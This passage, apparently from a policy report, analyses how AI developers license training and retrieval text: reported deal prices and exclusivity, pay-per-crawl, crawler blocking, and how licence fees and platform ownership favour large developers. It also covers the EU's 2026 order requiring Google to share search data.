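| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Press report |
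| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Press report |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Press report and company filing |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year, plus a variable part | Press report |
| Wiley and three buyers (Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Perplexity) | $23 million | Company filing |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | About $10 million | Trade press |
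| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a title, half of it to the author | Authors' association |

The best-known figure, News Corp's $250 million, comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. It is probably well informed, but the two companies did not announce it. Part of the payment is credits for OpenAI's own services, which cost OpenAI less to provide than the same sum in cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the credits also tie the publisher to OpenAI, because switching becomes expensive once the publisher has built those services into its systems. A developer without a popular commercial service has no comparable credits to offer.

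Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. It did not say how much each customer would pay. The figure of $60 million a year from Google comes from press reports, but it is consistent with the total.

Most deals have no public price. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly announced deals, with amounts for only 16. With ranges counted at their low end, the disclosed amounts total $677.3 million, less than half of what Anthropic will pay to settle *Bartz*. The deals with known prices are unlikely to be typical, since journalists have more reason to find out what News Corp earns than what a regional newspaper does. Averages based on them would probably overstate the usual price.

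The units also differ, since HarperCollins licenses books one at a time, while News Corp sells several years of access to an archive and a stream of new articles. If a non-fiction book contains 100,000 tokens, then at $5,000 a title, a billion tokens would cost $50 million, and a corpus the size of FineWeb-Edu (1.3 trillion tokens) would cost $65 billion. Nobody could fill a pretraining corpus at that price, so licensed text can only be a small addition to text that developers get for free. They will presumably buy it where they expect each token to be unusually useful.

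Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in which a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but the seller cannot then be sure that no copy remains. Web publishers happen to avoid part of this problem, because a developer can estimate the value of a newspaper's articles by training small models with and without the old copies in Common Crawl. Those copies also weaken the publisher's position when it tries to sell its archive, because the buyer may already have much of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue more generally that free collections such as Common Crawl hold down prices in private markets. If so, blocking Common Crawl's crawler raises the price a publisher can ask for its new articles.

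### Whether the News Corp deal is exclusive

One developer's use of an article does not stop another from using it, so the same text can be sold any number of times and most licences are non-exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify the Reddit, Dotdash Meredith, HarperCollins, Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Le Monde deals as non-exclusive. Under such a licence, a rival can buy the same text if it can afford the price.

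They code the News Corp deal as exclusive and suggest that this helps explain its high price, but the evidence that it was exclusive is thin. Their table cites no contract term to support the label, and the companies' announcement of May 2024 does not describe the licence as exclusive. The licence let OpenAI display articles from News Corp's newspapers in answers and use them to improve its products, but it did not cover the group's other businesses. One of those, HarperCollins, made a deal with Microsoft six months later, which shows that the group sells to more than one developer, though a contract for books could coexist with an exclusive contract for news.

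The price does not prove exclusivity either. The package includes the *Wall Street Journal*, the London *Times* and the *New York Post*, yet News Corp earns about $50 million a year from it, less than Reddit reportedly gets from Google under a non-exclusive licence. The exclusive label should therefore be treated as unconfirmed. An exclusive licence would harm competition more than a high price would, because no other developer could buy the articles while it lasted.

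### Who buys, and who gets paid

A few companies account for much of the known buying. Jia's team compiled 73 deals, 65 of which had a named buyer. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of those 65 (37%), Google in six and Perplexity in three. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals and also describe the market as relatively concentrated.

These figures count announced deals rather than the money spent on them. They would overstate OpenAI's share if it publicises its deals more than its competitors do, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas acknowledge that most data transactions remain private. The figures also do not show that smaller developers tried to buy data and failed. Some may be content with free text, or may have decided that a fixed annual fee is too great a burden for a small firm. The counts support the weaker claim that the visible market consists mainly of very large buyers.

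News accounts for the most deals, with 26, followed by images with 16, academic work with 15 and user-posted content with 14. Most sellers are organisations that have gathered large amounts of other people's work. Developers have little reason to negotiate with a single small website, so a small site that opts out may never receive an offer.

The people who wrote the text rarely get a share. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that 7 of their 24 deals pay the original creators and that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. The count of 17 is too high because it includes deals with unclear terms and some transactions where paying creators is hardly relevant, such as Salesforce's purchase of the data company Informatica. Jia and colleagues found mention of a split with creators in only six of 73 public deals. Only one of the six has a published amount, $2,500, which equals an author's half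 of the HarperCollins fee.

Unlike most newspapers, Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure. Reddit pays nothing to the users whose posts it licenses.

Jia's team argues that this threatens the future supply of text, because people who gain nothing when their work is used as training data have less reason to produce and maintain it. That is plausible for freelance writers who depend on fees, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and does not measure how much people write. Reddit's users wrote for free long before anybody licensed their posts. They may be more likely to stop because they resent the sale of their posts than because they aren't paid.

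### From training to retrieval

Several of the newer licence deals cover retrieval as well as training. In retrieval, the system fetches an article when a user asks a question and bases its answer on that article. Amazon's deal with the *New York Times* allows training and lets the Alexa assistant summarise the newspaper's articles. Google's contract with Reddit provides continuing access for search and training. Perplexity, which appears as a buyer in both collections of deals, mainly sells answers based on pages it fetches.

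Publishers have good reasons to prefer selling access for retrieval over selling copies for training. A news article is worth most on the day it appears, and a chatbot that retrieves news needs current articles. The developer has to come back every day for new articles, whereas it can reuse a training copy for years. Publishers may also have a stronger legal position on retrieval if the court in New York accepts Wikimedia's distinction. The data brokers that Pachal describes likewise sell mainly current information.

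How far the market has moved is harder to establish. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify deals by type of content, price, exclusivity and payment to creators, but not by use. The summary counts from Jia's team do not separate the two uses either. Contracts that cover both uses seldom state how much of the fee is for each. Adding up licence deals therefore exaggerates what developers spend on training text, perhaps by a wide margin.

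If a developer can't pay for retrieval, its assistant gives worse answers about recent news, however good its training corpus is. This is a serious commercial handicap, but it is a different problem from a narrower training corpus, and it would not show up in tests of the model without web access.

### Payment per request

Bilateral contracts require lawyers on both sides and a seller large enough to be worth the trouble. Cloudflare introduced an alternative, called pay per crawl, as a private trial in July 2025. A site owner can let a crawler in for free, block it or charge it a fixed price for each successful request. Payment works through a part of the web's basic protocol that had gone almost unused:

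1. The crawler requests a page and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature, so that an impostor cannot run up charges in its name.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price.
3. The crawler either gives up or repeats the request with a note that it accepts the price. It can also name the most it will pay in its first request and skip this exchange.
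4. The server delivers the page. Cloudflare records the charge, collects the money from the crawler's operator and passes it on to the site owner.

The system lets small sites charge without negotiating. It also suits small buyers better than an annual fee, because a developer that needs 10,000 pages pays for only 10,000. For pretraining, however, even tiny prices add up. The 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would cost $2.1 million at a tenth of a cent each, or $21 million at one cent, about what Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* per year. These prices are illustrative, since site owners set their own, and most of those pages are still free.

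A flat price per request also suits retrieval better than training. Suppose a newspaper charges one cent a page. A developer that collects a million articles for training pays $10,000 once and can keep using the copies, unless the terms of sale forbid it. A developer whose chatbot fetches the newspaper's pages a million times a day would pay $10,000 every day. To earn as much from training, a publisher would have to charge training crawlers far more per page, and a developer could then settle for similar text from open sites.

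Website owners' ability to charge also depends on keeping out crawlers that don't pay. Even if they do, a developer can still look for the same article in a reprint, in Common Crawl or at a data broker. Owners can therefore charge the most for text that is new, hard to find elsewhere and well protected from crawlers.

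## Why might blocks and licence fees favour large developers?

Licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025). If a publisher charges every developer the same annual fee, a small developer spends a much larger share of its money on it. Large developers can also negotiate more contracts, survive more lawsuits and use pages they copied before sites blocked crawlers. These advantages differ in strength, and some blocks hurt the largest developers most.

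Much of the evidence consists of arithmetic and of statements by companies with a stake in the outcome. Apart from isolated cases, such as Thomson Reuters's refusal to license its headnotes to Ross, there seems to be no public record of developers that sought a licence and failed to get one.

### The same fee on different budgets

Three deals with reported prices show how a fixed fee works. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, Reddit about $60 million from Google, and Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million from OpenAI. No single developer is known to pay all three fees, which total about $126 million a year. The example below asks what would happen if one did, and it rests on four assumptions:

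- Each seller offers every developer the same text at the same price.
- The credits in OpenAI's payment to News Corp count at face value.
- The three developers have $20 billion, $500 million and $20 million a year, and for each of them revenue equals budget.
- The licensed text raises a developer's revenue by 1%.

| | Large developer | Mid-sized developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $500 million | $20 million |
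| $126 million in fees, relative to revenue | 0.63% | 25% | 6.3 times |
| Extra revenue from the text | $200 million | $5 million | $200,000 |

Under these assumptions, buying licences is profitable only for a developer with more than $12.6 billion in revenue, since 1% of that sum equals the fees. The 1% gain is only an illustration. If the text raised revenue by 5%, the threshold would fall to about $2.5 billion. At 0.5%, it would rise to $25.2 billion, and even the large developer would lose money by buying them.

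A small developer could not afford the computing power to train a leading general-purpose model even if the text were free. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that licensing may not be a small developer's largest cost. Fees probably matter more to a mid-sized developer, which can pay for substantial training runs but could not also pay licence fees equal to a quarter of its revenue.

Charging by the book gives buyers more choice. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title works out to 3.8 cents a token for a book of about 130,000 tokens (somewhat longer than the one assumed earlier). A small developer could buy 100 books on one subject for $500,000, if the publisher agreed to so small a sale. But a billion tokens, or about 7,700 books, would cost $38 million, which is 0.2% of the large developer's revenue and nearly twice the small developer's revenue.

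Licensing a trillion tokens would cost about $38 billion, more than even the large developer earns in a year, so wealth only helps a developer buy selected additions to its training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that paying individual copyright owners more than negligible sums would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Today, by contrast, developers license a little text and collect the rest for free.

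### Fees that grow with the buyer

A fee tied to revenue would remove much of this disadvantage. If each developer paid 0.63% of its revenue, the large one would still pay $126 million, but the small one would pay $126,000. A bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 would similarly make payments to copyright owners reflect the developer's size.

Ed Newton-Rex told the Copyright Office that small companies were already sharing revenue with copyright owners, with no upfront payment. He founded Fairly Trained, which certifies models trained only on copyrighted work that their developers have licensed. Fairly Trained has certified more music models than any other kind. A record company can supply a large catalogue under one contract, so these arrangements may not carry over to web text.

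Revenue shares also do little to help developers that give their models away. Meta objected that no company could afford fees based on what other people do with its open models, or even track those uses. Meta had an interest in avoiding such fees, but a university that publishes a model faces the same difficulty and has no sales revenue to share. A publisher might let the university train for free, but a revenue formula gives the publisher no reason to do so.

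### The cost of making a deal

A developer that wants permission from 5,000 sites has to find their owners, negotiate with each one and keep track of the terms. If each contract cost $10,000 in staff time and legal fees, an invented but modest figure, the developer would spend $50 million before paying for any text. A small developer would have to spend the same amount to reach agreements with the same sites.

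Sellers also have contract costs, which can make small buyers unprofitable. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that owners have reason to sell to big and small firms alike. This is true in principle, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, but a publisher that spends $10,000 on a contract loses money if a university laboratory can pay only $5,000. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Copyright Office that even large owners would find it uneconomic to employ a huge staff of licensing agents to deal with thousands of small users.

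High negotiating costs therefore encourage large developers and large publishers to deal with each other. The Copyright Office concluded that direct licensing works best with companies that hold big catalogues of easily identifiable, high-quality work. CCIA, a technology trade group that opposed a licensing requirement, warned that developers would skip less prominent creators and build undiversified datasets, drawn mainly from the largest and probably most litigious owners. The known deals do mostly involve large sellers.

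These costs may also affect what counts as fair use. The Copyright Office considers unlicensed training harder to defend where licences are available, and easier where obstacles to licensing leave no working market to harm. Small developers might then keep free use of text that nobody can practically license, such as product reviews and personal blogs, but still face fees for much of the edited text, such as newspaper articles.

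Standard contracts could lower the cost of each deal, as could collective licences, under which one organisation licenses the work of many owners. A seller that controls many titles can also lower it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes how the start-up Perplexity licensed articles from *USA Today* and more than 200 local newspapers through a single deal with their owner, Gannett. The deal shows that a company much smaller than Google can buy news licences. But Perplexity is far better funded than a typical research group, so its deal is little evidence of whether developers with much less money can buy them too.

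### Who can survive a lawsuit

A developer can also train without permission and defend itself in court if an owner sues. US statutory damages resemble a fixed fee because the minimum depends on the number of works infringed, not on the developer's wealth. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, about 26,700 infringed works would use up the small developer's annual revenue of $20 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books and remained a leading developer, but the same sum would equal 75 years of the small developer's revenue.

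By late March 2026 there were 97 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to a count cited by Jurcys and Fenwick. Despite its licences, Perplexity was sued by News Corp's Dow Jones division and the *New York Post* in 2024, and by the *New York Times* in December 2025. A licence from one publisher gives no protection against a suit by another, so a developer may need money for both licences and lawyers.

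The music industry offers a counterexample. The start-ups Suno and Udio trained music generators on recordings without permission and later settled with Warner Music, which also granted them licences. One of Suno's investors said the investment would probably not have gone ahead if the company had begun with record-label deals. For some start-ups, risking a lawsuit is evidently more acceptable than seeking licences first. That strategy depends on investors who will fund a legal defence, and a university or a cautious company can't easily copy it.

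Small developers may also escape lawsuits because plaintiffs could win little money from them. Universities have some further reassurance from the Copyright Office, which considers non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the resulting model cannot reproduce parts of the works it was trained on, though the Office's opinion does not bind the courts.

If US courts decide that training is fair use, large developers will lose much of this advantage in the United States, but they will still be better able to buy access to closed sites.

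### Copies from before the blocks

R Street, a think tank that supports limited government, told the Copyright Office that a licensing requirement would favour companies that had "already amassed vast amounts of data". For web text, the strength of this argument depends on whether the copies already collected are public or private.

New developers can still download the text that Common Crawl archived before sites blocked its crawler, which narrows the head start of older companies. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 pages from each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015, all from the million most popular sites. Over 20% of the sampled tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. Fan's team found only 8% for FineWeb-Edu as a whole, probably in part because popular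 sites block crawlers more often.

Private copies made before sites blocked crawlers also widen the gap between large developers and smaller ones. Common Crawl collects only some of each site's pages, whereas a company with its own crawler could have copied a newspaper's whole public archive before the newspaper blocked it. Developers keep their collections secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much more they hold than Common Crawl does. The advantage should be largest for text that stays useful for years, such as explanations of science or history, and smallest for news.

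Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a dataset's value to a buyer depends on what the buyer already has, so old copies also affect the value of a licence. An established developer with a newspaper's old articles mainly needs the new ones, while a newcomer may need both. If the newspaper sells the archive and new articles only as a package, the newcomer gets more for its money, but the established developer has less to lose by refusing, so it can bargain harder.

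### News sites that admit only OpenAI

Some publishers let one licensed developer crawl their sites but block its rivals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found six examples in robots.txt files from September 2025: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the London *Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*. All six allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI developers by name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to licence deals.

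These examples don't show how common the practice is. The first three papers all belong to News Corp, so one contract probably explains half the list. A robots.txt file also doesn't show what a contract permits. A publisher might admit OpenAI's crawlers so that ChatGPT can show its articles in answers, under a contract that forbids training.

A site that admits only OpenAI's crawler has not necessarily signed an exclusive deal. OpenAI may be the only company that has paid for access so far. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify most licences as non-exclusive and report that *Le Monde* also sells to Perplexity. A rival that can afford a similar deal may gain access too, but one that cannot is shut out just as it would be if OpenAI had bought exclusive rights.

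Sources disagree on how common exclusive deals are. *Competition in GenAI*, by the think tank cep, reported that such deals between major developers and publishers were proliferating. Among the text deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented, only News Corp's is labelled exclusive, and the evidence for that is thin. For text, the publicly known terms therefore suggest that the main obstacle is more likely high prices than exclusive rights.

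### Why blocks by name can help small developers

Site owners who block crawlers by name tend to list the famous ones. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, sites that blocked at least one other organisation in the study also blocked OpenAI 91.5% of the time, but blocked Cohere, a much smaller developer, only 52.3% of the time. Cohere could therefore still crawl nearly half of the sites that blocked another organisation.

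Most small developers have no crawler of their own and rely on Common Crawl. Sites in the same comparison blocked Common Crawl 83.4% of the time. Large developers can often do without it because they run their own crawlers and can pay publishers for access.

Little-known crawlers may also benefit less from their obscurity than they did in 2024. Among the million most popular sites in late summer 2025, 10.6% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's. Some site owners have stopped listing crawlers by name and use a single wildcard rule to refuse them all, including ones they have never heard of.

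Longpre and colleagues describe academic and non-commercial users as "secondary victims" of a conflict between website owners and commercial developers. They also found that sites whose terms forbid only commercial use often have restrictive robots.txt files. A site may therefore block a university's crawler even though its terms would allow the university's research.

### What officials and scholars have said

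Several competition authorities have named data as a possible barrier to entry, usually alongside others. Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, list it with AI chips, computing infrastructure, cloud capacity and technical expertise. They work in the European Commission's competition department but wrote in their own names. From about 120 submissions, mostly from companies and business representatives, they concluded that some bottlenecks may qualify as barriers to entry. They also reported that people in the sector described it as very dynamic, with many players of different sizes.

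Portugal's competition authority has come closest to addressing this question. Its September 2024 paper discusses the shift from public to proprietary data and the risks of exclusivity, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's summary, *AdC identifies a series of competitive issues in data access* (2024). France's Autorité de la concurrence recommended balancing fair pay for copyright owners against developers' access to data. South Korea's regulator examined companies that exclude rivals by refusing access to essential data, according to MLex's *South Korea releases policy report on data issues in competition* (2025). These warnings and recommendations concern possible harms and don't establish that licence fees have driven any developer out of the market.

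The word "data" also covers very different things in these discussions. The passage on data in the G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), for example, is about the vast amounts of user data that large platforms collect. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) separates a company's own data from licensed data and public data, and stresses the limits of studying one market at a time. A rule that made news licences cheaper would not affect a platform's private store of user data.

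The Mercatus Center argues that data is not currently a barrier to entry. It treats the price of data as a capital cost, like the price of machinery, which investors will cover if a business looks promising. It counts a cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. As evidence, it cites the many developers that have entered the market and raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

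That evidence shows that free web text and ample investment allowed new companies to enter. It is weaker evidence of what happens when text costs money, because the same paper describes most popular models, including GPT-4, as trained entirely on public web data. It also has little bearing on universities, which cannot raise venture capital for a research project. The Association for Computing Machinery's technology policy committee told the Copyright Office that agencies such as the US National Science Foundation were unlikely to fund contacting every copyright owner.

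cep takes a middle position. It considers computing power the most important bottleneck and finds the market for models more competitive than it had expected, while its concern about training data has risen only moderately.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that licensing could affect competition but did not think this should change the fair use analysis. It left wider competition problems to antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces part of that law, had told the Office that conduct allowed by copyright law could still be illegal if it harmed competition. Antitrust law is better suited to exclusive contracts and refusals to deal than to differences in how much buyers can afford. A publisher that offered every developer the same non-exclusive licence for $60 million a year would probably break neither copyright nor competition law, even if only a handful of companies could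 pay.

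## What advantage do owners of search engines and platforms have?

Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, but it needs no such contract for YouTube, which it owns. A developer that licenses text has to negotiate the price and permitted uses, then negotiate again when the contract ends. A platform owner writes the terms its users accept, can change them later, and can deny competitors the same material. Google also runs a search engine that few websites can do without, so its crawler can access sites that block other AI developers.

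The terms and crawler settings are public, so outsiders can see what these companies allow themselves to do. But the companies mostly don't disclose how much of the material they use for training.

### Why sites let Google in

Google Search has held more than 90% of the European market for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A newspaper that blocks Google's search crawler, Googlebot, loses the readers who would have found it through search, but it loses few visitors, if any, by blocking OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. This explains why only 4.0% of the million most popular sites fully blocked Googlebot in late summer 2025, less than half the rate for GPTBot. Many subscription newspapers even let Googlebot read paywalled articles so that those articles can appear in search results.

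Google therefore usually already has a copy of a page when the site's owner refuses AI training. The refusal only limits what Google may do with that copy, and the owner needs different controls for different uses.

Websites can use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse AI training for the Gemini apps and for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, according to Google's overview of its crawlers. The refusal covers training, including of future Gemini models, and "grounding", Google's word for retrieving pages to support an answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reported that using Google-Extended does not lower a site's search ranking.

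Google's opt-out from Gemini training does not cover AI answers within search, including AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search. It also did not cover all training in 2025. At a US court hearing that May, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could train its own AI on pages whose owners had opted out of training for Gemini.

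Until June 2026, website owners who wanted to stay in Google's search results but out of AI Overviews had to use the "nosnippet" tag, which also removes the text preview under a page's link in ordinary results. Google then began testing an opt-out switch in Search Console, its service for site owners. It promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the switch as a ranking signal in the rest of search.

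| Control | What the owner refuses | What Google can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Training and grounding for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Use the page in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Nosnippet tag | Use of the page's text in AI search features | List the page in search, without an extract |
| Search Console switch | Links and grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | List the page in search, with an extract |
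| Block on Googlebot | New visits by the search crawler | Keep its old copies |

The Search Console switch does not apply to the Gemini app, as 9to5Google noted, so a site owner who wants to opt out of both Gemini and the AI search features also has to use Google-Extended. According to PPC Land, all sites are included in the AI search features unless their owners opt out.

A news site that opts out of Google's AI features may lose some Top Stories links as well as visits from those features. Search Engine Journal cites data from NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, showing that Google sometimes places Top Stories links inside AI Overviews in the United States.

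Google has the clearest advantage in retrieval. If a newspaper blocks every AI crawler by name but leaves its Google settings alone, Google can answer questions from that morning's articles, while a rival has to buy access or do without. Site owners can use Google-Extended to remove much of Google's advantage in training, but they have to trust Google to comply. They would still have to trust Google under the plan, recorded in its *Changelog* on 30 October 2026, to support a shared machine-readable signal for training preferences.

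### Regulators and publishers' pages

The Search Console switch resulted from a British regulatory case. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. In June 2026, the CMA ruled that publishers should have more control over Google's use of their content in AI search, according to the marketing agency Herdl. Google launched the switch for some UK sites on 3 June, and it took effect on 17 June, Digital Applied (2026) reported. By about the start of September, Google was extending it to other countries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global*.

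The switch lets a publisher withhold its articles but does not make Google pay for them. A single newspaper that opts out has little bargaining power, because Google can summarise another newspaper's report of the same event. It would have more if many other publishers opted out with it, or if it had information that nobody else had.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content. It is examining whether Google uses their pages for AI answers without paying them appropriately or letting them opt out and still appear in search. The investigation also covers YouTube, where Google can use creators' videos for AI while its policies keep rival developers from training on them. The Commission's antitrust investigations have no legal deadline, and opening one does not mean it has found a violation. Because the case concerns market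 power, it could change Google's conduct even if courts decide that copyright law permits training.

### YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X

YouTube's terms give the company a free, worldwide licence to use uploaded videos in its business and that of its affiliates, which include Google. The terms forbid others from collecting material automatically unless they run a public search engine or have written permission. Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains models on some YouTube videos. Since December 2024, creators have been able to let outside companies train on their videos too, but the setting is off by default. Creators had no setting to stop Google itself from training on their videos.

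Meta trains on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It began doing so in the EU in May 2025, after giving users a chance to object and after a court in Cologne declined to stop it. Outsiders need Meta's permission to collect the same posts automatically.

X, formerly Twitter, has belonged to the same group as the AI developer xAI since March 2025. X's November 2024 terms let it train AI models on users' posts, and in June 2025 it barred customers of its data service from using posts to train foundation models (large general-purpose models). Reddit, which does not develop a leading general-purpose model, has more reason to sell its data to all AI developers.

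Rivals can sometimes get around such terms. The *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. That year, two federal judges in California ruled against Meta and X in their suits against Bright Data, which collects and sells web data. One judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. The other held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. Login pages and limits on the number of requests may therefore protect a platform better than its terms do.

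It is hard to say how much owning these platforms improves a model. YouTube holds a vast amount of speech that developers can transcribe, and social networks have informal language and reactions to current events. But most posts are short and unedited, so they are a poor substitute for an encyclopedia or a newspaper archive. Neither Google nor Meta publishes the share of its training data that comes from its own platforms.

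### Why queries and clicks are a different asset

A search engine also records what people type, which results they see, which ones they open and how soon they return to the results. These records help it identify the page that best answers a question, but they do not contain the page's text.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who advised the European Commission on its order to Google, used one of his own searches to illustrate the value of search data, according to PPC Land. He typed "grand prix", clicked nothing, and then tried "grand prix attack". He spent 1.5 seconds on a page at chess.com and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit discussion, then left for a chess video and did not return. From this, a search engine can learn that the phrase may refer to a chess opening and that a video answered the question better than a well-known chess site.

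Competitors cannot buy or crawl such records on the same scale. The court in the US search case found that Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile phones. The gap matters most for unusual searches. Any search engine can find the capital of Switzerland, but a small one may never have received a particular question about a rare plant disease. Even for Google, 15% of each day's queries are new.

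These records help an AI developer mainly with retrieval. They can help a chatbot find the right page and show the developer's crawler which sites to visit first. They don't give the developer permission to copy those sites, so they don't help it get articles from a newspaper that blocks its crawler.

### The EU's order on search data

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share its European search records with competitors under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets rules for the largest online platforms. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states that AI chatbots with a search function qualify to receive these records and that sharing must start in January 2027.

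The law had required sharing since March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted the dataset Google already offered. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to delays and filtering. Google released the records quarterly, when they were on average 4.5 months old, and included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this filter removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. A separate estimate, cited by PPC Land, put the loss at over 99% of distinct queries but only about 42% of all searches, because Google had mostly kept the common searches, which rivals needed least.

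The new rules test the parts of a query instead of the whole. Google must delete a record if any word, name or address in it was searched by fewer than 50 people in the past year. Suppose that only a dozen people searched for "violin lessons for left-handed adults". The old rule would have removed the query, but the new one keeps it, because each word is common. Google must also:

- remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times;
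- delete the longest 5% of queries in each language;
- replace the user's location with a region, and check that at least 1,000 signed-in users share that region, type of device and language;
- break up search histories, leaving chains of at most three closely related queries.

The remaining record includes the query, the results shown and their positions, and what the user did with them. Google does not have to share its algorithms. It must wait at least seven days after a search before sharing the record, and each recipient can have access for up to five years. The Commission set both limits to encourage recipients to develop their own search technology. Recipients must delete records after 13 months.

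Recipients may use the data to improve search, including the part of a chatbot that retrieves pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The order therefore does not directly expand anyone's training corpus.

### Who can get the data, and at what price

A recipient must average at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives the full dataset and recheck them every year. These rules exclude most university groups and many start-ups. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that the rules shut out technically excellent newcomers that lack capital.

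OpenAI, by contrast, has far more users than it needs. It declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to PPC Land. If it applies and passes the audit, the order would help one of Google's best-financed rivals as well as smaller search companies.

Rijo reports that Google wanted a price based on the data's value, but the Commission limited the price to the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a capped return on the capital involved. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as sales to a very large search company, but never on sales to small or medium-sized firms.

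Recipients divide the recurring shared costs equally, whatever their size. If those costs were €10 million a year (an invented figure), ten recipients would pay €1 million each and four would pay €2.5 million each. The price should still be far below what the data is worth to a competitor, but equal shares and annual audits are a greater burden for a small company than for OpenAI. Google has until January 2027 to complete its price offer. From 16 November 2026, applicants could request samples, including 1,000 free rows, according to Google's page on the programme.

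### Google's objections

Google appealed to the EU's General Court in late September 2026 (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court for interim measures to halt the data sharing, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

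Google's main argument against sharing search data is privacy. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it objected that unfamiliar firms would receive people's private searches without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. It also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive quoted by Schwartz, added that once the queries left Google's data centres, hackers could reach them, and that most of the companies receiving them would not be European.

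Google's best evidence was a test described to the Commission by one of its scientists, Sergei Vassilvitskii. He said a Google team had re-identified individual users in under two hours from data processed by the proposed method. Desfontaines replied that the team had based its claims on the April draft, ignored the contracts and audits that bind recipients, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, and mostly not checked whether its identifications were correct. Desfontaines has an interest in the dispute as the Commission's paid adviser, though he previously led Google's anonymisation consulting team.

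He also conceded that some of the risks Google found were greater than the Commission was willing to accept. The Commission then raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000, enlarged the regions and reduced the data on advertisements. So the test revealed weaknesses in the draft, but it is much weaker evidence against the final order.

Some privacy risk remains because, as Wolters Kluwer's commentary points out, a query made up only of common words can still be unique. If only one person had searched for violin lessons for left-handed adults, the new rule would still keep the query. The rule makes the data more useful to rivals, but it also lets through some queries that might identify a person. The order protects only the person searching, so someone else's name can stay in the data if enough people have searched for it. The commentary calls the final safeguards a real improvement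 but expresses doubt that they meet the EU's general standard for anonymous data.

It also criticises the pricing. Because Google will earn little from sharing the data and may lose users to the recipients, it has reason to delay or to make the data less useful. This is a reasonable worry, because few companies wanted Google's earlier dataset. The annual audits check the recipients' conduct, while the Commission has to make sure that Google's data is good enough. Companies that break the DMA risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue.

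### The US search remedies

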